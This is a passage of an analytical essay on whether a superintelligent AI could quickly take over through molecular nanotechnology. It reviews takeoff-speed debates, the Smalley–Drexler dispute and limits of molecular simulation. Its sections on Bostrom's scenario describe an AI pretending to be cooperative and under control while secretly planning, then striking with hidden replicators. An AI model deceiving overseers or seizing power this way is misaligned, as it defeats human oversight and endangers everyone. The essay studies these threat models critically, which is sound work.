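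### Fast minds and fast machines

Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" explained why an AI's intelligence might jump, and nanotechnology plays almost no part in it. He again expected self-improvement either to stall or to explode, and argued that a gentle takeoff would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns". The AI could also take over or rent more computers, perhaps expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

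The claim about diminishing returns is weaker than it sounds. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence, and suppose it improves at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{\,p}$$

where *c* sets the overall speed and *p* describes how much extra intelligence helps. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is 2, intelligence becomes infinite after a finite time, which really means that the model breaks down. But if *p* is ½, and *I* starts at 1, then

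$$I = \left(1 + \frac{ct}{2}\right)^2$$

and the AI keeps improving without either stalling or exploding. Any value of *p* between 0 and 1 gives steady growth of this kind, so a gentle takeoff doesn't need a precise coincidence. Hanson made a related objection. He said that dozens of factors usually affect one another and still add up to exponential growth, and that leaving most of them out makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

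In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) presented it as an open question how much more intelligence an AI would gain by using the intelligence it already had to improve itself. He called this gain the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". Nanotechnology could affect the answer by providing faster computers, but the question would be the same without it.

A short exchange near the end of the 2008 debate best shows how much Yudkowsky's forecast relied on nanotechnology. Hanson estimated that an AI would need to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to ruling the world, measured by its total capacity to get things done, which he compared to economic output. To do this in a week, the AI would have to double about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that this "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the last stage, after the AI has nanotechnology.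 He expected people to spend some years getting the AI to the critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by some more afterwards.

The next day, Yudkowsky wrote that his main argument did not need a one-week takeoff and would also hold for one that took two years. Hanson answered that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

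| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| An AI's intelligence rises from below human level to far above it within days | Fast self-improvement, perhaps with many more computers |
| Other AI projects can't catch up with its thinking | Fast self-improvement, and discoveries that others can't quickly copy |
| It can disable its rivals within days | A fast means of physical action, such as nanotechnology or existing weapons |
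| It can replace human industry within days | Nanotechnology, or something else that grows as fast |
| The outcome depends mainly on its goals | A lasting lead, which could take days or years to build |

Yudkowsky's case for making the first AI safe depends mainly on the last of these claims, so it could hold without nanotechnology. The expectation that the outcome would be settled before anyone could react depends on much more than that claim.

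### Bostrom's takeover scenario

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a project dominate the world. He argued that the chance of gaining one depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Two independent projects would probably not go through takeoff at the same time if it lasted hours, days or weeks, but several probably would if it lasted decades. Even a large lead does not guarantee control. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but never used this advantage to take over the world.

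Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build an AI that still needs their help. It then becomes better than they are at designing AI and rapidly improves itself. In the third phase it plans in secret, perhaps while pretending to be cooperative and still under control. In the fourth it acts openly, but only when it is strong enough that secrecy no longer matters.

Nanotechnology appears mainly at the end, as one possible weapon. Bostrom suggests the AI might use self-copying biotechnology or nanotechnology because it would need only a microscopic amount to start. The replicators could spread around the world too thinly for anyone to notice. At a set time, tiny factories everywhere could produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Bostrom also describes Yudkowsky's mail-order route as one way for the AI to get its first molecular machines.

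An AI that could keep its plans secret might spend years preparing a sudden attack, so this scenario relies more on deception than on fast manufacturing. Bostrom also mentions that an AI might gain power through politics, financial markets or existing weapons, although he thinks these routes might be needlessly slow compared with machines that work at molecular speed.

### Ordinary growth until the end

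Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought economic growth would give plenty of warning. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. That is growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the world economy's normal rate and fast enough for everyone to notice. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the version that changes everything, and the worse version is already useful. Companies would therefore make a lot of money from AI, and invest heavily in it, long before any AI could take over.

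Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this in an exchange published on LessWrong in November 2021. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look fairly ordinary until a sudden catastrophe. He thought weaker AIs would exist, but that regulation and other obstacles would stop them from transforming most of the economy before then.

Yudkowsky's view is easier to defend if the AI takes over using nanotechnology. An AI that almost knows how to make an assembler might earn nothing from that knowledge, while a slightly better one might gain enormous power. But in "Total Nano Domination" Yudkowsky argued that self-copying comes in degrees, and that factories would become cheaper step by step. A machine that makes 90 percent of its own parts would be extremely valuable, and its owners would want to sell what it made. For the economy to keep growing at its ordinary rate until the takeover, the AI would have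 to pass through these stages quickly or in secret.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast they could test. Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent for a similar challenge. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view that AI can improve in jumps, but it has little bearing on whether an AI could turn such a jump into physical power within days.

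### Many services instead of one agent

By 2019 Drexler had come to doubt that there would be a single first AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he pointed out that companies develop AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a text or designing a part. He expected them to automate more and more of these jobs, including developing new AI. Progress could become very fast, but it would come from many separate systems and the people who use them. No single system would have to improve itself or have its own long-term goals. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

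The 2019 version partly returns to the technical AI of *Engines of Creation* and has much less in common with the book's genie machine. One service might design a molecular machine, another might look for faults, and people could decide whether to build it.

Drexler argued that a world with highly capable AI services could use them to prepare for a dangerous agent, so that if one appeared later, it would face defences as advanced as anything it could invent. In Yudkowsky's terms, the agent would no longer be a first mover.

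The Foresight Institute's researchers also looked for alternatives to a single winner. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed several decentralised ways to reduce the dangers of nanotechnology and AI without putting anyone in overall control. They treated secure computers as a precondition for the rest, because an attacker who can take over other people's machines can also take over their defences.

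Both proposals require people to develop the services, secure the computers and build the defences before a hostile AI could act. If an AI could get from a basement laboratory to full molecular manufacturing in a couple of days, as Yudkowsky thought in 2000, defenders who started only when the AI appeared would be too late. If it needed several years of visible laboratory work, defenders could use the services to develop molecular manufacturing first.

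## Whether molecular assemblers are physically possible

Premise 1 is that molecular assemblers are physically possible. If they aren't, a six-hour lead in nanotechnology gives no advantage. The premise's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley supported nanotechnology in general. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in the field, and he campaigned for a national research programme. But he thought Drexler's assemblers could never work, and that talk of their dangers might end public support for the rest of the field.

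### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001). The electrons that hold atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so an arm that adds one atom to a structure also disturbs the atoms around it. Smalley concluded that the machine would need a separate arm to control each of those atoms too. He counted five to fifteen atoms in an ordinary reaction, all within about a nanometre. The arms would be made of atoms too, so their tips would be too thick to fit into that space. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it and often wouldn't come off in the right place.

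Freitas and Merkle answered that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it, which experimenters had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. The remaining atoms don't need arms, because their existing bonds hold them in place. If even a single tip were too thick, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine would only have to join them. The ribosome works in much this way, joining ready-made amino acids rather than handling single atoms.

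This answers the fat fingers problem as Smalley first stated it, though the loose wording of *Engines of Creation* gave him some reason to picture assemblers handling single atoms. He also imagined up to a billion placements a second. Drexler and several colleagues replied that *Nanosystems* proposes a million a second, and that diamondoid machines working at Smalley's rate would overheat and decompose within milliseconds.

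Freitas and Merkle also used the ribosome to answer the sticky fingers problem. If the problem were as fundamental as Smalley claimed, ribosomes couldn't release the proteins they make. So at least some molecular machines can release what they carry, but this doesn't show that a tool could release carbon above a diamond surface. In later simulations, one such tool had difficulty doing so.

### Water and enzymes

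In a 2003 open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, arguing that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need "Smalley fingers". *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter that December with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange.

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought it would have to work in water and so could never make anything unstable in water. Living things can't produce silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, for example. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, this was "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

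Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes and would need no solvent, since conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together. Chemical groups mounted beside the reactive ones could imitate the useful effects of a solvent. He thought engineers could deal with damaged parts as they do in any factory, by including spares.

Smalley was wrong to say that enzymes work only in water. In a research summary in The Scientist's *Chemistry*, the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov reported that enzymes can work in organic solvents containing little or no water. Those solvents are still liquids, so this doesn't refute Smalley's broader claim that an enzyme-like tool needs a liquid. But chemists make diamond and semiconductors by depositing them from a vapour, so useful chemistry can happen without one. In a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*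 (2004), Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse his claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had written that if some conditions give the wrong product, engineers should choose other conditions or make something else. Smalley expected this to leave them with very few reactions that work reliably.

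A little arithmetic helps to separate two things that could go wrong. Drexler argued that an arm acts as a strong catalyst because it makes the molecules collide in the best position more than a trillion times a second. If it holds them together for a tenth of a microsecond, they collide 100,000 times. Let *p* be the chance that one collision produces the intended reaction. The chance that nothing happens is then about

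$$e^{-100{,}000\,p}$$

Even if *p* is only one in 3,000, the reaction would fail to happen about three times in 10¹⁵. So Drexler has a good answer to the worry that reactions would be too slow.

But the extra collisions also give unwanted reactions more chances. If an unwanted reaction has a chance *q* per collision, the share of wrong products is

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

however long the arm waits. Drexler calculated that a stiff arm would choose the wrong site about once in 10¹⁵ placements. For the chemistry to be as reliable as that, the unwanted reaction would have to face a higher energy barrier than the intended one. In the simplest model, the difference at room temperature is

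$$kT \ln(10^{15}) \approx 0.9\ \text{electronvolts}$$

or about a quarter of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. Some reactions do differ by this much, but an assembler would need such a gap at every step, against every other reaction that the positions of the molecules allow.

Neither man showed how many reactions meet this standard. Smalley gave no proof that there are few, and Drexler referred him to *Nanosystems*, whose analysis he said had withstood ten years of scrutiny. Smalley unfairly took the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him, when a design can be possible long before anyone knows how to build it. But it was reasonable to ask for an experiment, and Drexler had none to offer. The two never resumed the argument, and Smalley died in 2005.

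### Machines that shake and stick

Richard Jones, a physicist who works on soft materials such as polymers, made a more careful case against Drexler's machines. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he wrote that he didn't think the machines broke any physical law, but that Drexler's supporters underestimated how differently matter behaves at small scales. He considered their approach the least likely to succeed.

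Jones used the popular picture of a tiny submarine in a blood vessel to explain the differences. At that scale water would behave like an extremely thick liquid, so the submarine would stop almost as soon as its engine did. Molecules would constantly knock it about, and its own parts would flex. It would also probably stick to the first surface it touched, because forces between surfaces become much more important as things shrink. A cube ten atoms wide has 48.8 percent of its atoms on the surface, compared with 0.6 percent for a cube a thousand atoms wide.

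The first of these problems doesn't apply inside a nanofactory, which would contain a vacuum. The other two do, and Jones turned them into research questions in his blog post *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

He first questioned whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers had drawn gears and bearings with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. But the atoms on a clean surface usually rearrange themselves, and some very small diamond crystals have a coating that resembles graphite. *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a forum post, replied with the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its outside. It melts at 270 degrees Celsius and crystallises again without turning into graphite, so small pieces of diamond can be stable if hydrogen covers them.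 But an assembler has to remove hydrogen from a spot before it can add carbon there, and the bare spot must hold its shape until the carbon arrives.

Jones next asked about vibration. He accepted Drexler's method for calculating how much an arm wobbles, but pointed out that *Nanosystems* applies it only to the tip of one arm. In a real machine, the mounting would wobble too. If it were as flexible as the arm, the two together would be half as stiff as the arm alone, which would raise the calculated error rate to about one in 150 million. A stiffer mounting would solve this, and diamond is more than stiff enough, but every part between the tip and the workpiece has to be stiff too.

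The same forum post noted that scanning probe microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. This is true, and it shows that vibration in the last few atoms of a tip doesn't prevent such precision. But these microscopes are large instruments on heavy bases, so they provide little evidence about whether an arm and mounting only a few hundred atoms wide would be steady enough.

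Friction makes both problems worse. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that the bare surfaces of molecular arms would have to slide over one another without lubricant, because at that size a lubricant molecule would act more like grit. Jones agreed that clean diamond has very low friction, but he found the estimates in *Nanosystems* much too low where he could compare them with detailed simulations. When a machine stretches its bonds too far, some of the energy driving it turns into random vibration, or heat, which makes its surfaces more likely to rearrange.

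*Nanosystems* only outlines an electric motor. Jones thought the design ingenious but doubted it would be easy to build. The motor depends on electrons jumping across a tiny gap, and the current changes exponentially with the width of the gap, so the parts would have to stay in position very precisely despite vibration.

Jones also asked how a factory could take in raw material without letting in oxygen or water, which would react with the machinery. The pumps in cell membranes, which supporters often cite as an example, are flexible and don't have to be perfect. Jones asked for a rigid valve that keeps out every foreign molecule. A commenter suggested accepting a few errors per million.

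A single filter that admitted one in a million foreign molecules would let in far too many. Making a kilogram of diamond from acetylene, which has two carbon atoms per molecule, takes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. If foreign molecules were as common as acetylene outside the filter, about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ would get in. Three such filters in a row would reduce this to about 25 million, provided they failed independently. Phoenix's nanofactory has well over 10¹⁵ fabricators and could lose 25 million of them without much harm. The factory therefore needs good filters, though not perfect ones, and nobody has designed one atom by atom.

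The last challenge was how to get from present technology to such machines. Freitas wanted to improve scanning probe microscopes until they could do mechanosynthesis. Drexler preferred to start with soft machines made from biological molecules and use them to build harder ones. Jones could not see how anyone would move from a wet, flexible system to a dry, rigid one, because the two need incompatible environments and design principles.

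Jones told a commenter that if he were refereeing a proposal for a $50 million programme, he would reject it but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies. He called it "simply not credible" that anyone could develop the technology in 15 years.

### The National Academies' verdict

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress got one from the US National Academies, which published it in 2006 as four pages of a larger report on the government's nanotechnology programme. Open Philanthropy found that the review committee had identified no specific mistakes in Drexler's calculations. But the committee wrote that the speed, error rates, efficiency and range of reactions of future factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

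People on both sides could cite the review. It looked for errors and found none, which is mildly encouraging, but the committee also said that Drexler's questions were hard to evaluate because they fell outside both ordinary science and ordinary engineering. Scientists usually test things that exist, and engineers usually design things they can build soon. The committee recommended funding experiments to connect the theory with something measurable.

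Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, reporting that it had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But Open Philanthropy noted that the Society gave the subject only two pages and seemed to have in mind the free-moving assemblers described in 1986, so the criticism may not apply to nanofactories.

Open Philanthropy also interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, who worked on neurotechnology at MIT. The interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. The two sceptical physicists disagreed about where to start. Moriarty favoured probe microscopes, while Jones was more hopeful about soft methods such as DNA nanotechnology (Open Philanthropy 2014).

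### What laboratories have achieved

The Nanofactory Collaboration made the most direct attempt to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal looked into what had happened to the group. Every publication on its list appeared to be theoretical or computational. Only one experimental team had joined, led by Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had written a detailed critique of the group's proposals in 2004 but still thought them worth testing.

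In one of the theoretical papers, researchers simulated a tool designed by Smalley's opponents. It was made of small diamondoid cages, with two germanium atoms at the tip holding a pair of carbon atoms. The tool presses the carbon pair against a diamond surface. This step should go easily, because bonding the pair to the surface lowers the energy by about 3 electronvolts. The tool then has to pull away and leave the carbon behind, which takes about 5 electronvolts. Pulling the pair back up with the tool takes less energy, so the carbon can stay stuck to the tool, which is Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. In five simulated attempts, the germanium tool left the carbon in place only once, and a version with silicon at the tip never did.

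A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal thought this unlikely because it meant that the system always ended up in the higher-energy state. But the energy of the final state may not determine which bond breaks. When a machine pulls two things apart, the bond that can withstand the least force breaks first, and that force depends on how steeply the energy rises as the bond stretches. A bond that takes more energy to break can therefore still break at a lower force. Only an experiment could show which simulation was more accurate.

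In the simulations, two of these tools also fused if their tips met, and a tool could pull hydrogen from the side of its neighbour and become useless. A factory would therefore have to keep all its tools apart.

Moriarty's team never tested the tool. It gave up on diamond after ten months, mainly because researchers need to see the surface atoms to know whether they have placed anything, and apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and used a microscope tip to operate a mechanical switch on its surface. This counts as mechanosynthesis in a modest sense, but the tip only rearranged atoms that were already there.

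Other groups have had more success with easier materials or less ambitious goals:

| Result | What it achieved | What an assembler would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon letters, 1989 | A microscope slid 35 atoms into place one at a time | Strong bonds and a solid object |
| Silicon atoms, 2003 | A tip moved chosen atoms by mechanical force alone | Building upwards, many times over |
| Molecular arm | An arm picked up a molecule and put it down in another place | Control by position; changes in acidity drove this arm |
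| Nanocars | Molecules with four wheels crossed a surface at up to 300 nanometres an hour | Much more speed |
| DNA origami | Strands folded into designed boxes, spheres and flasks | Stiff materials and placement by machine |

A nanocar at top speed would take about eight years to cross a finger. A microscope that placed one atom a minute would need about 1,900 years to build Drexler's replicator, which would contain a billion atoms. *Nanosystems* calls for more than a million operations a second from each device, at least 60 million times the microscope's rate.

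DNA origami avoids the speed problem because huge numbers of strands fold at the same time without anyone steering them. One team has used a DNA device against tumours in mice. The technique shows that people can design and make complicated molecular shapes. But the strands find their partners by drifting and colliding in water, so it is weak evidence about whether a machine could build a stiff object by pressing its pieces into place.

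The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. By titotal's account, the project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing even a few carbon atoms on diamond. One reader replied that at least two private companies were still pursuing the goal. The route that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published in 2025 was a plan for experiments and added no experimental results. Titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

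This record is better evidence about how difficult assemblers are to build than about whether they are possible. One team worked on diamond for less than a year, with much less money than it wanted, and stopped because it couldn't see the surface. Simulations had predicted problems with the tool, but theorists had missed this obstacle, which experimenters knew about.

### The argument from living cells

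Drexler's most persuasive evidence is that living cells copy themselves. Their existence disproves early critics' claim that heat or quantum effects would make any machine at the molecular scale impossible. Drexler also argued that engineers ought to do better than evolution, which works blindly and with soft materials, because they can choose their designs and materials freely.

Jones drew the opposite conclusion in Physics World. Evolution has had billions of years to adapt living machinery to the conditions at very small scales. Cells use random motion to move molecules and sticky surfaces to make parts assemble themselves. Their proteins are flexible, so they can work by changing shape. Jones thought that anyone who wanted to build powerful molecular machines should copy these methods. On this view, cells are good evidence that soft, wet machines can work, but weak evidence that machines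 made of diamond can.

The ribosome does not prove that a machine could build diamond in a vacuum. A ribosome makes a chain by adding each new piece to one end, and the chain then folds up without help. Diamond is a solid lattice in which each interior atom is bonded to four others. No living thing is known to build diamond, and none does its chemistry in a vacuum.

Freitas and Merkle asked why proteins should be the only kind of precise structure that a machine can assemble. There is no general reason why they should be, but chemists have a specific reason to expect trouble with carbon. Yudkowsky suggested that enzymes for making diamond might be physically possible, and that evolution never found them because several mutations would have to occur together. The forum post *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* argues that the obstacle is chemical. When enzymes join carbon atoms, they rely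 on nearby groups of atoms to stabilise the half-finished product, and many such reactions pass through a temporary double bond. A carbon atom that already has three fixed bonds to its neighbours can't form a double bond. Attaching the fourth neighbour therefore takes a highly reactive fragment, which an enzyme in water can't easily make or control.

One commenter at first doubted this, because cells form bonds between carbon atoms all the time when they make fats, but later agreed that it would be very hard. The commenter could still think of a few possible routes, all with serious problems.

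This objection is much stronger against some versions of Drexler's idea than others. The arms in his design are meant to carry highly reactive fragments, and they work in a vacuum so that the fragments don't react with anything else. The chemistry therefore doesn't rule out a finished nanofactory, but it is a problem for Yudkowsky's mail-order route, in which proteins have to build the first machines made of harder materials.

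### Whether stronger bonds make better machines

Yudkowsky argued that proteins are a poor building material because weak forces hold them together, which he compared to static cling. In 2023 titotal objected that this description was false. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold a protein's chain together, and breaking a mole of them takes hundreds of kilojoules. The folded shape depends partly on hydrogen bonds, at around 10 kilojoules per mole, and on van der Waals forces, at less than about 4, but some proteins also have covalent links that hold the folds in place.

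In the forum discussion *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking about the weakest link. Steel beams held together with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape, and the strong bonds along a protein chain likewise don't help if the folds come apart first. He again blamed evolution's difficulty with changes that are useful only in combination. A wheel is no use without a bearing, for example, and he knew of only three cases of evolution producing a freely rotating wheel.

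Yudkowsky admitted that bone was an awkward case. Its mineral has ionic bonds, which come from the attraction between opposite charges, and he thought they were about as strong as the bonds in diamond. He attributed bone's weakness mostly to its irregular structure and internal fault lines.

His critics thought this exception undermined the rule. The strength of a large object usually depends less on its bonds than on how cracks spread through it. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* gives the tensile strength of some manufactured diamond films as 230 to 410 megapascals, while *Nanosystems* projects more than 50,000 for large components. Small flaws account for much of this gap, so flawless parts might be far stronger, but choosing diamond is not enough to get that strength. Many weak bonds can also hold as well as a few strong ones, as they do between the fibres in wood, which lie side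 by side over a long distance. The post also lists several more proteins that rotate, including ones that unwind DNA, and suggests that rotation is rare in cells because it is seldom useful.

A physicist in the discussion thought that carefully structured carbon composites could still outperform the best natural materials, but by less than tenfold, which is far below the ratio of the bond strengths.

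An assembler's arm mainly has to be stiff, so Yudkowsky's preference for diamond is sound for the arm, and the argument about strength partly missed the point. But strong bonds are a problem at the arm's tip. As titotal pointed out, an enzyme holds its molecules with weak forces, helps them react and then releases them, while the simulated germanium tool had to bond firmly to its carbon and then tear itself free. titotal compared this to laying bricks in gloves covered with superglue.

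In principle, a machine could have a stiff arm and a weak grip, but the grip can't be too weak. At room temperature, a molecule held by a single hydrogen bond of 10 kilojoules per mole would shake loose in less than a billionth of a second, so enzymes use several weak bonds at once. A tool that did the same would need a pocket shaped to fit the molecule it carries. This is close to what Smalley meant when he said the arm would need something like an enzyme on the end.

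Yudkowsky now relies less on diamond in his argument. After titotal's first article, he said he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" led people to object that nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. He also suggested that a superintelligence could take over algae and make them build computers. Such machines would avoid most of Jones's objections, but at first they would grow only about as fast as algae, and they could make only what chemistry in water allows.

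## Whether assemblers could be designed with few experiments

Even if assemblers are possible, an AI would need a working design before it could order any parts. Premise 2 is that a superintelligence could do most of the design work by calculation. Drexler expected assemblers to run any remaining tests, but none would exist to help with the first one. How far an AI could get without that help depends largely on how well computers can predict what molecules do.

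Physicists already know the main law governing ordinary chemistry, the Schrödinger equation, which determines how electrons behave around atomic nuclei. Solving it exactly would show whether a tool tip leaves its carbon atoms on a surface or keeps hold of them, but the amount of computing required grows extremely fast with the number of electrons.

### The cost of exact answers

Electrons repel one another, so a program can't work out what each one does separately. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the states open to them. Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, reported the largest such calculation up to that time. It covered a single magnesium atom. The atom has 12 electrons and the program allowed them 100 states, so the number of arrangements was

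$$\binom{100}{12} \approx 10^{15}$$

The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer, and even then it was exact only for those 100 states.

Two magnesium atoms would have 24 electrons and 200 states, which gives

$$\binom{200}{24} \approx 6 \times 10^{30}$$

arrangements. If the time grew in proportion, the same supercomputer would need about six trillion years. A tool tip with a few dozen atoms is hopeless by this method.

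*Go Green* (2024) explains that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements has much effect on the energy, so chemists can look for the important ones and ignore the rest. Other approximations reduce the computing time further. For CCSD(T), a very accurate method, computing time grows as the seventh power of the size of the system. According to *Condensed Matter Systems Exposed to Radiation* (2023), methods that scale this steeply can typically handle up to several tens of atoms. Density functional theory, the most widely used method, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of their arrangements, and its computing time grows as the cube of the system's size.

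Doubling the number of atoms therefore multiplies the cost by

$$2^3 = 8 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2^7 = 128$$

Suppose both methods took an hour for 20 atoms. (In reality the cubic method would be much faster from the start.)

| Atoms | Cost grows as the cube | Cost grows as the seventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 40 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 200 | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 2,000 | 114 years | 11 billion years |

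With a million times as much computing power, an AI could simulate 100 times as many atoms using the cubic method, but only about seven times as many using the accurate one. To do much better, it would need a better algorithm.

The third and seventh powers describe particular methods, so a critic can't use them to prove that no faster method exists. *Building bridges* (2019) reports that few calculations with density functional theory at the time went beyond 1,000 atoms. But versions whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms had already handled more than a million. These versions save time by using the fact that what happens at one atom depends mostly on its surroundings, but they are hard to make stable and accurate.

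### How much accuracy a designer needs

Density functional theory would give exact energies if chemists knew the formula for one term, exchange-correlation, which covers the subtler effects that electrons have on each other. The formula is unknown, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network to supply the term, using about 400,000 energy differences calculated with slower, more accurate methods. Its average error on a standard set of tests was about 0.12 electronvolts, lower than that of the leading methods in a class that needs more computation. Chemists would like an error below about 0.04 electronvolts.

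These errors sound small, but the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. At room temperature an error of 0.12 electronvolts changes the predicted rate by a factor of

$$e^{0.12/kT} \approx 100$$

while an error of 0.04 changes it by a factor of about five. Luise and colleagues note that computer searches for new molecules and materials still send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction of them fail.

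However, a designer can choose reactions for which such errors don't matter. For an assembler to make only one wrong bond in 10¹⁵, the unwanted reaction needs a barrier about 0.9 electronvolts higher than the intended one. If the AI used only reactions with a calculated gap of at least 1.5 electronvolts, the real gap would still be large enough after an error four times the average. The usual reply to complaints about simulation is that a robust design like this doesn't need an exact simulation. But fewer reactions will pass the stricter test, and the margin protects only against the unwanted reactions that the designer thought to calculate.

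### What happens at surfaces

The head of a molecular nanotechnology company argued in a forum that unexpected behaviour is especially likely at surfaces, where an assembler does all its work. They said that simulations practical to run don't predict how the atoms on clean silicon and gold surfaces rearrange themselves. They added that the company had great difficulty matching its experiments to its simulations, even though the simulations took days or weeks to run.

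Density functional theory includes a term for exchange-correlation, which programs approximate, so the entrepreneur overstated the problem in adding that the theory ignores it altogether. Common approximations handle van der Waals forces (weak attractions between molecules) badly, but programs can add a correction for them, as the one by Luise and colleagues does. In 1992 physicists used the theory to reproduce a rearrangement of silicon's surface in which the repeating pattern covers 49 times its normal area. But experimenters had worked out that structure seven years earlier, so the physicists knew which pattern to calculate. Finding it among all the alternatives without a microscope would have been much harder.

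The theory sometimes predicts the wrong position for a molecule on a surface. Experiments show that carbon monoxide on platinum binds most strongly on top of a platinum atom, but the standard approximations put it in the hollow between several atoms. The difference in energy is small, but a machine that reached for the molecule at the predicted position would miss it.

Many chemists now use neural networks trained on the results of density functional theory to make similar predictions far more quickly. *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis* (Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on *HetCat26*, a set of tests for work on catalysts. The models predicted the energies of surfaces well and, to the researchers' surprise, the barriers to reactions too. The best three had average errors of about 8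 to 12 percent. Most did worse at predicting how strongly molecules stick to a surface, and they often chose the wrong site. The researchers scored the models against density functional theory rather than experiments, so a model that repeated the theory's mistake about carbon monoxide on platinum could be marked correct.

An assembler would also contain structures unlike anything in the training data, and the networks are much less reliable on such structures. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar molecular fragments. Errors were often 10 to 100 times larger than on familiar molecules, and good results on familiar molecules did not reliably predict good results on the new combinations. *Dyna-Mat* (2026) mentions earlier tests in which models made large errors on unfamiliar surfaces and systematically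 underestimated energy barriers. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether such models can discover new physics and how to judge whether the models are good.

An AI could partly solve this problem by running a slower calculation on a small piece of any unfamiliar structure and retraining the network on the result. Creed and colleagues report that retraining often takes very little data. Retraining this way requires computing time but no experiments. It can't correct errors in the slower calculation, though, and the AI would need either a still slower method or a measurement to correct those.

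### Protein folding as a precedent

Yudkowsky answers this kind of doubt by comparing it to earlier doubts about protein folding. He recalled in 2023 that critics had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict a protein's shape. He had thought this was the hardest step toward nanotechnology, so he had claimed only that an AI could solve special cases by choosing proteins that fold unusually predictably. AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

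The critics had reasons. If each of 100 links in a chain could take just three positions, the chain would have

$$3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$$

possible shapes, far too many to check. Simulating the folding directly is also hopeless with accurate methods. The simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and many proteins take milliseconds to fold, so it would need around a trillion steps.

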